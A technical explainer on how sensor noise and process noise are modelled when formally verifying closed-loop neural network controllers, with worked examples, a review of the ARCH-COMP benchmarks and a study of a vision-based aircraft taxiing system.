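# Modelling Sensor Noise and Environment Noise When Verifying Neural Network Controllers

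## Where noise enters a loop controlled by a neural network

A neural network controller takes in measurements of a physical system, such as a position or a camera image, and outputs a command, such as a steering angle. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each command changes the plant's state, which the sensors then measure to give the controller its next input. Verifying the loop means proving, from the plant's equations and the network's weights, that it meets a safety requirement from every starting state in a stated range. The proof covers only the errors that its author wrote into the equations. Before a computer can check the loop, the author must therefore specify the size of each error, such as a sensor misreading, a gust of wind or tyre slip, and where it enters the loop.

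For example, Boeing built an experimental system around a network called TaxiNet to taxi an aircraft along a painted centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how the network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A steering rule turns these estimates into a command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

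One equation describes a single step of such a loop:

x_next = f(x, π(x + v)) + w

Here x is the true state, the aircraft's actual offset and heading. The sensor error v is the estimate minus the true state, so the controller reads x + v. The controller π turns that reading into a command u, the function f describes the aircraft's motion, and w represents disturbances that act on the aircraft itself. If the aircraft is 2.0 m to the right of the line and the camera system estimates 1.4 m, then v is −0.6 m. The controller steers left too gently, and the aircraft ends the step further right than it would have with a perfect camera. A crosswind in the same step moves the aircraft a few centimetres through w, regardless of the controller's command.

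TaxiNet is part of the sensor in this equation, so v includes the network's errors and π is only the steering rule. In most systems that verification tools handle, the network is π itself and receives numbers from another device.

### Going round the loop

The starting state is uncertain, so a proof begins from a set of states, usually a box such as "between 1 m left and 1 m right, heading within two degrees". Widening this box doesn't account for a poor sensor, because the starting state varies only once, and a controller without the sensor noise v in its equation still reads the true state at every step.

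Sensor error, or measurement noise, enters the loop next. In the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), a perception block turns the state into a noisy observation, and the network computes a command from that observation alone. The noise therefore affects the true state only through the command.

After the controller issues a command, the nosewheel may turn a little less than ordered. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for controllers trained by trial and error, models this actuator error in a separate module from those that disturb the observation and the environment's dynamics. The equation above has no term for this error. If the plant multiplies the command by a matrix B and adds the result to its motion, an actuator error a adds an extra Ba, and the engineer can enlarge w to include it. Otherwise, the error has to go inside f, next to π.

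Process noise w acts last, on the plant. It includes gusts, bumps and the difference between the equations of motion and the real aircraft. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) keeps v and w as separate terms with separate limits, writing them as ν and ω. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) uses one disturbance signal and two matrices, the first for its effect on the state and the second for its effect on the network's input. Setting the first or second matrix to zero leaves only measurement noise or only process noise, respectively. When both are nonzero, the model can describe a gust that pushes the aircraft and shakes the camera at once. Two independent noise terms can cover that case only by also allowing combinations that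 never happen.

### Wind, fog and "environment noise"

Process noise is often called environment noise, which causes mistakes because measurement noise can also come from the environment. Wind is process noise because it moves the aircraft, but fog only degrades the image, so it belongs in the measurement noise v. The two can be told apart by imagining the command fixed for one step, since process noise would still change the next state and measurement noise would not.

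Researchers who simulate bad weather mostly model it as a disturbance to the sensors. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) subjects the driver-assistance program Openpilot to fog, rain and different lighting, and specifies that these conditions affect only perception, not the vehicle's dynamic response. *Lost in Fog* (2026) adds synthetic fog to a driving model's camera images, up to a density that leaves about 100 m of visibility, and lists it alongside pixel noise and sudden exposure changes. For the taxiing aircraft, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover, so a single runway position can produce six different images. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability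 Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) also count a tunnel that blocks GPS as perceptual uncertainty, although the tunnel is part of the environment.

Some weather must be modelled as both sensor noise and environment noise. Real rain blurs the camera's view and makes the road slippery, but the simulated rain in the Openpilot study only blurred the view. A proof that used that simulator's noise model would miss the longer braking distance.

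Fog also raises a problem of units, because it acts on pixels while v is in metres and degrees. Lin and colleagues handle this by treating the state estimate as the true state plus a bounded error, whatever the cause of the error. They argue that this loses no generality because the bounds can always be wide enough to contain every error met in use, though wider bounds make the result more conservative. This is mathematically correct, but someone still has to find out how large the errors get in fog.

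### Sets, distributions and time

There are two common ways to describe the values that noise may take. Worst-case noise is described by a noise set, which gives only limits, often one interval per sensor channel. The proof must hold for every value within those limits, including the most harmful one at each step. Random noise is described by a probability distribution, and the result is then usually a probability of failure. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the second approach with TaxiNet, modelling the camera and network probabilistically and calculating the chance that the aircraft ever reaches an error state.

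The two descriptions don't convert exactly into each other. Everett assumes that the distributions are unknown but have known, finite limits, and uses only those limits in the calculation. A Gaussian distribution has no finite limits, so Everett suggests cutting it off at a confidence interval. The worst-case proof then doesn't apply to any run in which a reading falls outside the interval, which becomes more likely as the run gets longer. An interval of three standard deviations contains 99.7 per cent of single readings, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent readings falls outside it is about 24 per cent.

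How the error behaves over time matters as much as its size. A camera mounted slightly askew adds a fixed bias, while electronic noise takes a new value at each step. Other errors drift, as in Lin and colleagues' study of a lunar rover that estimates its motion from images in the dark. Their error bound grows by 0.1 m per second in each position coordinate and 0.02 radians per second in heading until the rover switches on its headlights.

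If a proof covers worst-case noise that can change at every step, it also covers any fixed bias within the same limits, because the noise could take the same value each time. A proof that assumes a fixed bias doesn't cover noise that changes between steps. A noise set as wide as the drift at the end of the run covers the drift throughout, but it also includes errors that can't occur in the early steps.

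Independent random errors centred on zero tend to cancel over many steps, but a bias does not, so a low failure probability under independent noise gives no assurance about a misaligned camera. Darkness behaves more like a bias because it makes many consecutive images hard to read. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and builds a separate probability model for each.

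### What a proof about the loop consists of

Most tools work with reachable sets. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the loop can be in, over all allowed starting states and all allowed noise. For a task with a goal and regions to avoid, Everett and colleagues define "verified" to mean that the last reachable set lies entirely inside the goal and no reachable set along the way touches a forbidden region.

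Computing these sets exactly is intractable for a loop with a neural network in it, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. If the larger set avoids every forbidden region, so does the true one. If it touches a forbidden region, the cause may be a real failure or only the extra states in the over-approximation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore labels such a result inconclusive and warns that it does not imply an unsafe system. A method is sound if it never reports safety when the model allows a failure. Simulation isn't sound, because a thousand safe runs can all miss the one combination that causes a failure, although a single unsafe run is enough to disprove safety.

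The verified region is the set of starting states that a method has proved safe under the stated noise. One way to find it is to compute the backward reachable tube, which contains every starting state from which some allowed noise leads to failure within the time horizon. All states outside the tube are safe for that long.

A certificate is a function of the state whose change from one step to the next proves the required property without computing trajectories. A Lyapunov function acts like a store of energy that shrinks at every step until the system comes to rest, while a barrier function marks a boundary that the system cannot cross. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, describe the usual check, in which software searches rigorously for a state where the function violates the required conditions and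 proves that none exists. They add that such exact checks can be hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. Wang and colleagues prove something similar with an invariant set, a region that the loop never leaves once inside. Neither kind of proof has to be limited to a fixed time horizon.

This section concerns the closed loop, but a large body of work checks the network alone. Such a check might show that the steering command stays within certain limits whenever every reading is within 0.5 m of the truth. Wang and colleagues use a bound of this kind as one part of their proof. The bound alone doesn't establish whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because a small steering error repeated for 20 seconds can carry it off the edge, while the controller may correct a large error at the next image. The closed loop is also harder to analyse. Everett points out that each output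 affects the next input, so any looseness in the bound on one command carries over to the bound on the next.

### What the standard benchmarks contain

ARCH-COMP is the field's yearly friendly competition for closed-loop tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, ranging from cruise control to spacecraft docking. Its introduction cites the fragility of neural networks under slight input changes as a reason for the work, but none of the benchmarks changes the network's input. In the report's general form of the loop, the network receives the plant's exact state.

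| Place in the loop | Uncertainty in the 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A range of starting states in every benchmark |
| Sensor error v | None |
| Response to the command | Aircraft avoidance (VerticalCAS): the pilot may choose among up to three accelerations |
| Process noise w | Unicycle: an error of up to ±0.0001 added to the acceleration |

The unicycle, a simple model of a car, has a tiny disturbance. If the disturbance stayed at its limit for the full 10 seconds and the network did not correct for it, the speed would change by 0.001, a tenth of the width of the range of starting speeds. JuliaReach, one of the four tools, models the disturbance as a fixed bias of unknown size. Akinwande and colleagues, who ran their own tool on most of the same suite, let the disturbance take a new value at each step, so they prove a stronger result than JuliaReach does. Their formal definition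 of the loop includes a set of disturbances to the dynamics but no sensor error.

In VerticalCAS, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must avoid the other aircraft for every permitted response by the pilot. All three tools that attempted it fixed the response in advance, either to the middle acceleration or to the one that brings the aircraft closest together (the "worst" response). This choice can change the result. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the case with the middle response but found a violation with the worst one. Verifying a case with the worst response still doesn't prove the requirement, because the most dangerous response for one second may prompt a better advisory in the next, so another sequence of responses could be more dangerous overall.

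The navigation benchmark comes closest to modelling sensor noise. One of its two controllers was trained on sets of perturbed states, which should make it less sensitive to sensor errors, but during verification it receives the exact state, as in all the other benchmarks.

Results reported as "verified" also differ in ways unrelated to noise. CORA's entry for balancing a pole on a cart covers a starting box with each side cut to 40 per cent of its original length, or about 2.6 per cent of the original volume. The tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously, whereas in the benchmark it reads the state at intervals and holds its command in between. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools verified the same controller.

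All four tools verified the cruise-control benchmark. They showed that the following car keeps its safe distance for five seconds from every starting state in the box, provided the car in front brakes at one prescribed setting and the network receives the exact distance and speeds. This result doesn't show whether the car would stay safe if its radar overestimated the distance by half a metre. To check that, somebody would have to add the sensor noise v to the equations, choose its limits and run the tools again.

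## Why the same error gives different verified regions

An engineer who knows that an error never exceeds 0.2 still has to decide whether to enter it in the equations as sensor error v or as process noise w. The two choices can give different verified regions for the same plant and the same network. The reason is easiest to see in a plant with linear equations:

x_next = Ax + Bu + w

The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, and B describes how the command u moves it.

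### Sensor error rewritten as a disturbance

With a perfect sensor the network commands π(x), and with a sensor error it commands π(x + v). Adding and subtracting Bπ(x) separates the loop's normal behaviour from the effect of the error:

x_next = Ax + Bπ(x) + B(π(x + v) − π(x)) + w

The term B(π(x + v) − π(x)) enters the equation in the same way as w, so every sensor error acts on the plant like a disturbance whose size depends on the network. The network's Lipschitz constant L measures its steepness as the most its output can change per unit change in its input. The disturbance is at most ‖B‖ × L × ‖v‖, where ‖B‖ is the furthest that a command of size one can move the state in one step. L can be a local value because only the steepness between the true state and the reading matters.

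Sensor error also disturbs the system only in directions the actuators can move it. In the taxiing aircraft model that Lin and colleagues use, the aircraft rolls at 5 m/s and the command sets its rate of turn. If a misread image changes the command by 0.1 radians per second for a tenth of a second, the heading changes by 0.01 radians and the aircraft moves about 2.5 mm sideways. A larger change in the command increases both effects in proportion. A misread image can't slide the aircraft 10 cm sideways without turning it, as a gust on a wet taxiway can.

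A small sensor error causes no disturbance where the network's output is flat. For example, a controller that already commands full steering will usually still command it after a small misreading, so π(x + v) equals π(x). Process noise has none of these limits, so the proof must allow for its full size at every state and in every direction its noise set contains.

The same reasoning works for a nonlinear plant, where the disturbance is f(x, π(x + v)) − f(x, π(x)).

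### A worked example

The following loop has one state, which is the distance from a target at zero:

x_next = 1.2x − sat(k(x + v)) + w

Without control, the distance grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller multiplies its reading by a gain k, and the function sat clips the result to between −1 and 1. This controller is a very small neural network, because sat(z) = relu(z + 1) − relu(z − 1) − 1, where relu(z) is the larger of z and zero. A start is safe if the state stays bounded and eventually settles near the target.

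With k = 1 and no noise, the controller's output isn't clipped when x is within 1 of 0, and x_next = 0.2x. When x is above 1, the controller applies its maximum correction of 1, and x_next = 1.2x − 1. This is smaller than x as long as x is below 5. At 5, the plant adds 1 per step and the controller removes 1, so the state stays there. The same holds for negative x by symmetry, so all starts inside ±5 are safe.

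With process noise of up to 0.2 pushing outwards, the worst next state far from the target is 1.2x − 0.8, which is smaller than x only when x is below 4. A state that starts at 4.1 moves to 4.12, then to 4.144, and passes 5 on the thirteenth step if the noise keeps pushing the same way. The verified region therefore shrinks to ±4.

A sensor error of up to 0.2 has no effect near the edge of the region. When the state is 4.9, the reading lies between 4.7 and 5.1, and the controller pushes with full strength for every value in that range. The error can change the push only when the state is below 1.2, where the reading can fall below 1. The worst next state there is 0.2x + 0.2, which is at most 0.44, so the verified region stays at ±5.

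The difference grows with the size of the error. With k = 1, process noise above 0.8 leaves no verified region, whereas with sensor error the loop still brings every state that starts within ±5 back toward the target until the error reaches 4. However, a sensor error of 3 can keep the state 3.75 from the target.

Near the target the comparison changes. While the output isn't clipped, the loop follows

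x_next = (1.2 − k)x − kv + w

If the noise adds at most d per step, the state settles within d / (1 − |1.2 − k|) of the target, which is the half-width of the residual set. For process noise d is 0.2, and for sensor error it is 0.2k, because the controller multiplies the error by k. With k = 0.7 the half-width is 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28 for sensor error and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 for process noise. With k = 1 both give 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With k = 1.2 the factor 1.2 − k is zero, so the half-width equals d, which is 0.24 for sensor error and 0.20 for process noise. A high gain corrects gusts quickly but also passes more of the sensor's error into the plant.

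| Result, for errors of up to 0.2 | k = 0.7 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe starts, sensor error | ±5 | ±5 | ±5 | ±5 |
| Safe starts, process noise | ±4 | ±4 | ±4 | ±4 |
| Residual, sensor error free to change each step | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Residual, constant sensor bias | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Residual, process noise free to change each step | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
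| Process noise large enough to cover the sensor error | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Safe starts proved with that process noise | ±4.3 | ±4 | ±3.8 | ±3.4 |
| Residual proved with that process noise | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

If both kinds of noise act at once with k = 1, the safe starts are those inside ±4 and the residual is 0.50.

### Replacing sensor error with process noise

Some verification tools accept process noise but not sensor error, so their users have to convert sensor error into process noise. The conversion is sound if the process-noise set contains B(π(x + v) − π(x)) for every allowed sensor error v and every state x the loop can visit. With k = 1, process noise of ±0.2 meets this condition. The resulting proof is valid, but it does not cover starting states between 4 and 5, even though they are safe.

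Modelling a sensor error of up to 0.2 as process noise of up to 0.2 ignores the gain k. With k = 1.2 this is unsound, because the sensor error can disturb the plant by 0.24. The predicted residual is 0.20, but the real loop reaches 0.24. With k = 1.6, the predicted residual is 0.33, but the real loop reaches 0.49.

The sound conversion verifies fewer starting states because one noise set must cover every state, including those near the target, where the network is steepest. A noise set that depends on the state avoids this. In the example, it would contain only zero beyond a distance of 1.2, and the proof would recover the full ±5. Lin and colleagues do the equivalent by bounding the commands that the network could give in each state under any allowed sensor error, then letting an opponent choose any command within those bounds. This loses precision only if the bounds include commands that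 no allowed error produces. The bounds include none in the example, but they might with two motors, because a box of commands pairs the highest value for the left motor with the highest for the right, even if no single misreading causes both.

Lin and colleagues also fix the controller before starting the calculation. Their method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, normally searches for the best possible command at each true state. If they had kept that search and listed sensor error among the disturbances, the result would have described an ideal controller with perfect sensors, not the network they wanted to verify.

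The bounds on the command must depend on the state. Everett and colleagues criticise methods that compute one range of commands for a whole set of states and then apply both extremes at every state in it. With k = 1 and states between −1 and 1, the commands range from −1 to 1. Pairing every state with every command gives next states as far as 2.2 from zero, although the true limit with sensor error is 0.4. Repeating the calculation gives 3.64 and then 5.37, so after three steps the method proves nothing useful about a loop that settles within 0.25. Methods that track noise through reachable sets differ mainly in how much of this dependence they keep.

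The formula ‖B‖ × L × ‖v‖ can also be loose. Wang and colleagues tested this on a network that balances a pole on a cart, with errors in the pole's measured angle. A proof based on the Lipschitz constant could tolerate errors of up to 0.014 degrees. When they bounded the network's output range directly, and allowed the pole to lean by up to 0.7 degrees, they could certify errors 5.3 times as large. They estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can only understate the network's steepness, so the comparison favoured the Lipschitz method.

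Converting process noise into sensor error almost never works. In the example with k = 1, suppose the state is 4.5 and a gust pushes it outwards by 0.2. For a misreading to have the same effect, the controller would have to push with a strength of 0.8, which means reading 0.8 instead of 4.5, a sensor error of −3.7. No misreading can imitate an inward gust of 0.2, because the controller is already at its limit. A proof that accounts for gusts only by widening the sensor error will therefore miss real failures wherever the actuators saturate, and in every direction they can't push.

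When one source causes both kinds of noise, the two effects may add or cancel. Wang and colleagues split the network into a linear part K₀ and a remainder. The noise then reaches the state through the matrix BK₀D_w + B_w, where D_w is its effect on the sensor and B_w is its direct effect on the plant. In the example with k = 1, a gust that moves the state by 0.2 and shifts the reading by 0.2 in the same direction has no net effect near the target, because the controller removes the push in the same step. If the reading shifts in the opposite direction, the total is 0.4 per step and the residual is 0.50.

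### Enlarging only the starting set

Another shortcut is to widen the box of starting states by the sensor error and verify without noise. In the example with k = 1, the state then shrinks by 80 per cent per step near the target, so the predicted residual is zero, but the true residual is 0.25. A requirement to stay within 0.1 of the target after ten steps would pass this check, although the real loop can violate it.

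The shortcut is also too strict about the starts. If the widened box has to fit inside ±5, the starts can't go beyond ±4.8, although the sensor error makes none of the starts between 4.8 and 5 unsafe. The result is therefore wrong in both directions. Widening the box further can't fix it, because the effect of a starting error dies out in a noiseless loop, however large the error is.

### A constant bias and an error that keeps changing

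With k = 1.6 the controller overcorrects, and each step multiplies the state by −0.4. A constant sensor bias of 0.2 pushes the state by 0.32 per step in the same direction, but the effect of each push changes sign and shrinks to 40% at every later step. The total is 0.32 × (1 − 0.4 + 0.16 − …) = 0.32 / 1.4, or about 0.23.

An error that changes sign along with the state makes all these pushes add up. The sum becomes 0.32 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 0.32 / 0.6, or about 0.53. The state never quite gets there, because the controller's output clips first. The true limit is 0.49, and three steps are enough to reach it from the target:

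- At 0, an error of −0.2 moves the state to 0.32.
- At 0.32, an error of about 0.186 moves it to −0.425.
- At −0.425, an error of −0.2 moves it to 0.49.

The middle error is smaller than the maximum of 0.2. With the maximum error, the state would go to −0.448, the output would clip on the next step, and the state would then reach only 0.46. Testing only the largest errors can therefore miss the worst case.

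For the three lower gains, the bias and the changing error give the same residual because 1.2 − k is not negative, so the effect of each past error keeps its sign. Someone who tested only those controllers might conclude that a fixed bias is always the worst error. Process noise follows the same pattern. With k = 1.6, a constant push of 0.2 shifts the state by 0.14, while a changing push of up to the same size can shift it by 0.33. A tool that models a disturbance as a fixed but unknown number, as JuliaReach does for the unicycle benchmark, would miss more than half of the larger shift.

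Random testing is also a poor way to find the worst sequence. Wang and colleagues simulated a linearised model of their pole for a million steps with random errors of up to 0.07 degrees in the measured angle, and the pole never leaned by more than about 0.073 degrees. They then calculated how much an error at each earlier step would contribute to the final angle, and chose the sign of every error so that all the contributions added up. Within 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds, errors of the same size made the pole lean by 0.44 degrees. The sequence excited the loop's resonance, much as someone pushes a swing in time with its motion. (If the errors really are random and independent, such a sequence is very unlikely, and a proof about probabilities can take this into account.)

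### Controllers that switch abruptly

Some controllers jump from one command to another. A network that chooses from a list of commands, such as "climb" or "descend", jumps when two options score equally. No finite L exists at a jump, so the bound on the equivalent disturbance fails.

Suppose the controller in the example always pushes with full strength towards the target, so its command is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the reading. Near zero, even a tiny misreading can change the command by 2. Process noise of 2 would cover this, but that exceeds the controller's maximum command of 1, so the proof would verify nothing. Without noise, the real loop brings back all starts inside ±5 and then stays within 1 of the target. A sensor error of 0.2 leaves the safe starts unchanged and only increases the residual from 1 to 1.24.

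A different substitution works here, which is to follow the reading y = x + v instead of the true state:

y_next = Ay + Bπ(y) + w + v_next − Av

The controller receives y exactly, so its steepness no longer matters, but the loop now has process noise of up to (1 + ‖A‖) × ‖v‖, which is 0.44 in the example. A proof with that noise covers readings inside ±2.8 and therefore true starting states inside ±2.6. This region is much smaller than the real one of ±5, but the method is sound for any controller, including a discontinuous one.

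In *Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback*, Messina, Tuna and Teel use the same idea to prove a general theorem about discrete-time control loops with a fixed time step. They assume that the plant's next state depends continuously on its current state and the command, and that the controller's commands stay bounded on bounded regions. If such a loop remains stable under sufficiently small process noise, then it also remains stable under sufficiently small sensor errors. The proof evaluates a Lyapunov function at the sensor reading instead of the true state.

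The sensor error that a controller can tolerate can be very small, and it depends on the time step. For example, suppose a vehicle on a line moves at a speed of 1 towards the nearer of two targets, at −1 and +1. It reads its position every 0.1 seconds, so it moves 0.1 per step. At position 0.05, an error of −0.06 makes it read −0.01 and drive left to −0.05. An error of +0.06 then sends it back, and this can repeat forever. Errors below 0.05 can't trap it. If the vehicle reads its position every 0.01 seconds, this limit falls to 0.005. By contrast, a headwind can hold the vehicle in the middle only if it cancels the vehicle's full speed, no matter how often the vehicle reads its position.

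Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues prove this in *Hybrid MPC* for every memoryless controller, one whose command depends only on the current reading. If the controller has to choose between two separate targets and moves the state by less than δ per step, errors smaller than δ can keep the state near the boundary between the two choices. If a vehicle has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other, such errors can keep it on the wrong side or make it crash. The problem comes from the choice, not from fast sampling as such. For a vehicle with a single target, Tuna and colleagues give a controller whose final distance from the target is proportional to the error, however short the steps are.

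### The classical results in continuous time

The tolerated error shrinks to zero as the time step does. In that limit, Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, arbitrarily small sensor errors can keep the state near the boundary for as long as it stays in the region under study. Errors that hold one value for a while and then change are enough. The proof assumes that the controller's commands stay bounded on bounded regions, that trajectories exist from every starting state, and that near each boundary point some trajectories go each way.

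A forced choice can arise even with one target and no obstacle. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* describes a vehicle that can move only along circles passing through its target. From the top of a circle it can reach the target in either direction, so the controller has to switch from clockwise to anticlockwise somewhere. If the vehicle is just left of the top and the sensor places it just right of the top, the controller drives it back towards the top. Repeated errors of this kind make it oscillate around the top, which engineers call chattering. Sontag calls small actuator errors "not a serious issue", because the switching controllers he discusses stabilise the system despite them and despite small errors in the model.

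Ledyaev and Sontag proved that a plant has a memoryless controller that tolerates small sensor errors at arbitrarily fast sampling if and only if it has a control-Lyapunov function with a continuous gradient. A control-Lyapunov function is one that some available command can always decrease. For the vehicle on circles, every such function has a crease, where the gradient is discontinuous, so the vehicle has no such controller. In the known example, the crease is on the vertical axis, where the controller switches. If a plant has a smooth control-Lyapunov function, its controller can be discontinuous and still tolerate small errors. Sontag gives an example with three states that no continuous controller can stabilise, but that a discontinuous controller can stabilise while tolerating small errors.

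Other work from this period draws the same distinction between the two kinds of noise. Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag (2004), in *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization*, construct controllers that keep the effect of an actuator error of any size in proportion, in a broad sense, to that size. They guarantee only that the controllers tolerate small sensor noise. In *Flow Stability of Patchy Vector Fields and Robust Feedback Stabilization*, the controllers withstand external disturbances, but the sensor error must have a small total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of all its changes over time. This condition allows a small constant bias but excludes persistent jitter.

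A ReLU network can't avoid the problem, even though its output is continuous. In the example with two targets, it has to command "left" near one target and "right" near the other, so its command must be zero somewhere in between. The vehicle stops there even with a perfect sensor, so verification would fail for that starting state without any noise. Making the network steeper around zero only shrinks the set of problematic states nearby.

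### Waiting and remembering

The theorems above concern controllers that react instantly and remember nothing, which suggests two remedies. One is to wait between decisions. If the vehicle on circles keeps to its chosen direction until it is clearly past the top, the next misreading can't reverse the decision. Sontag shows that this works for any plant that some command signal can steer to the target from every start. If the readings come often enough for stability, and the error stays below a constant times the shortest interval between readings, the controller brings all starts in a bounded region to within a chosen distance of the target. *Feedback stabilization and Lyapunov functions* contains a similar result, which tolerates an error "commensurate with the sampling rate". Sontag (1999), in *Clocks and Insensitivity to Small Measurement Errors*, extends the approach to every system that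 can be stabilised by any means, including a controller with memory.

Waiting makes the controller slow to react when conditions really change. The other remedy is to store the current choice and change it only when another is clearly better. Sanfelice and colleagues apply this to a robot arm that carries objects to one of two destinations, at −1 and +1 on the horizontal axis. Each destination's Lyapunov function is the squared distance to it, and the arm may switch only when the function for its current destination is at least 1.3 times the other. On the line between the destinations, the reading must be about 0.065 past the midpoint before the arm may switch. Smaller errors can't make it switch back and forth, however often it samples. Tuna and colleagues use a similar margin for controllers that plan several steps ahead, which keep their previous plan unless a new one is better by a set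 factor.

Such controllers are called hybrid because they combine continuous motion with discrete switches. Prieur, Goebel and Teel show that if some command signal can steer a system to a bounded target set, the system has a hybrid controller that withstands small sensor noise, actuator errors and external disturbances. To verify such a controller, the engineer has to include its memory in the state x. Otherwise the model describes a different controller that reconsiders its choice at every reading.

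### A smooth controller that still fails

Jumps are not the only cause of extreme sensitivity. Freeman constructed a plant with two states that a smooth controller stabilises from every start. Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, give its equations. The plant is simple in rotated coordinates η₁ and η₂, in which the first decays on its own and the second grows faster the further out the state is:

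η₁' = −η₁ and η₂' = (η₁² + η₂²)η₂ + u

The prime marks the rate of change. The command u = −(η₁² + η₂² + 1)η₂ makes both coordinates decay. But the sensor measures the unrotated state x, and the rotation angle equals the squared distance from the target.

This controller handles process noise very well. The rotation doesn't change the distance r from the target, so without noise r shrinks at a rate equal to r. A disturbance of strength d added to the motion of x can hold the state at most d from the target, for any d.

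At distance r, a sensor error of e in the measured distance rotates the coordinates by about 2re radians. If e is 0.01, the rotation reaches half a turn at a distance of about 157. The controller then gets the sign of η₂ wrong and pushes the state outwards with a force that grows with the cube of the distance. Freeman proved that with any continuous, memoryless controller with fixed rules for this system, sensor error can drive the state to infinity in finite time from some starting states, however small the permitted error is.

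This is consistent with the usual experience that continuous controllers tolerate small errors. Sanfelice and Teel point out that if the plant and the controller are continuous, then for every bounded set of starting states, the loop tolerates some positive error. In Freeman's plant, that error falls towards zero as the set grows. Verification over a bounded box can therefore succeed for this plant, but the noise bound holds only for that box. An engineer who doubles the width of the box has to check the bound again, because at twice the distance, half the error is enough to turn the controller's coordinates around.

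## Setting the noise bound from sensor and camera data

The examples above assumed a sensor error of up to 0.2. For a real sensor, the engineer has to work out the limits from measurements, in five steps:

1. Record the sensor's readings together with the true state. A simulator provides the true state directly, while a real vehicle needs a second, more accurate instrument. The controller under test should do the driving, because another controller would visit other places and meet other errors.
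2. Choose the error variable. This is usually the estimate minus the true state, with one value per channel.
3. Choose the coverage, which is the fraction of observed errors that the noise set must contain.
4. Find limits for each channel that reach this coverage. They don't have to be centred on zero. If a camera always places the aircraft between 0.1 and 0.5 m too far left, the interval from −0.5 to −0.1 is less than half as wide as ±0.5.
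5. Make new recordings, which played no part in setting the limits, and count how many of their errors fall inside.

The last step tests only the noise set. The safety of the loop still needs a proof, because simulation can miss unsafe states. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of their lunar rover from each point on a grid of starting states, and missed many of the unsafe states that their reachability calculation found. The simulated estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so they showed no sign of the missing states.

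### The taxiing study

Lin and colleagues also set limits from data for the taxiing aircraft. The network estimates the aircraft's offset, p̂, and its heading, θ̂, and the steering rule sets the rate of turn:

u = tan(a·p̂ + b·θ̂)

The original gains are a = −0.013 and b = −0.44, with the offset in metres and the heading in radians. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and rolls for 20 seconds. It fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline, which means leaving the runway. Boeing's limit is 1.5 m.

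The noise set comes from running the network on a test set of runway images from the flight simulator X-Plane and plotting a histogram of the errors in each channel. For any chosen coverage, the histograms give a symmetric limit on the offset error and another on the heading error. For each pair of limits, computing the backward reachable tube on a grid of about a million states took at most two seconds on a graphics card. The computation didn't have to approximate the controller, because the command always falls as either estimate rises, so the most harmful error at any moment is at one end of its interval.

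The starting state is safe up to a coverage of 0.9968. At 0.997, some sequence of allowed errors takes the aircraft off the runway. The difference is only two images in 10,000, so the result depends on a few of the worst images. With 10,000 independent images, the standard error of an estimated coverage of 0.997 would be about 0.0005, more than twice the gap. Reducing the standard error to 0.0002 would take about 75,000 images.

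Heading errors do so much harm because of the steering rule. If the network's heading estimate is always one degree off, the aircraft settles on a line 0.59 m to one side of the centreline, since that is the only place where the two terms in the command cancel. A constant heading error of 17 degrees is enough to reach the edge of the runway, even with a perfect offset estimate. The sideways shift per degree is proportional to b/a, so the gains determine how much heading error the loop can tolerate.

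Lin and colleagues then repeated the calculation at a coverage of 0.997 for many pairs of gains. They found a region of pairs that keep the aircraft on the runway, which they plot without listing values. Outside this region, the aircraft can fail in two ways. If the offset gain is too strong, the aircraft overcorrects when the network's position estimate is wrong and swings off the runway. If the heading gain is too strong, the aircraft drifts off course while the network's estimates indicate that it is aligned with the centreline.

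The proof holds again with the new gains, but the coverage of 0.997 was measured on the original test images. An aircraft with different gains takes a different path, so its camera may capture more of the images on which the network is inaccurate.

Because the calculation uses only the limits and not the images behind them, an engineer can also reverse the steps by first finding the largest errors that the loop tolerates and then counting how many new runs stay within them. The engineer then doesn't have to choose a coverage in advance, and the result is a proportion whose standard error is easy to calculate.

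### Coverage over a whole run

A coverage of 0.9968 applies to a single image. If the controller uses one image per second and the errors are independent, the errors on all 20 images in the run fall inside the limits with probability 0.94. At ten images per second, the probability is 0.53. These figures are lower bounds on the probability of safety, because the aircraft may still stay on the runway after an error outside the limits.

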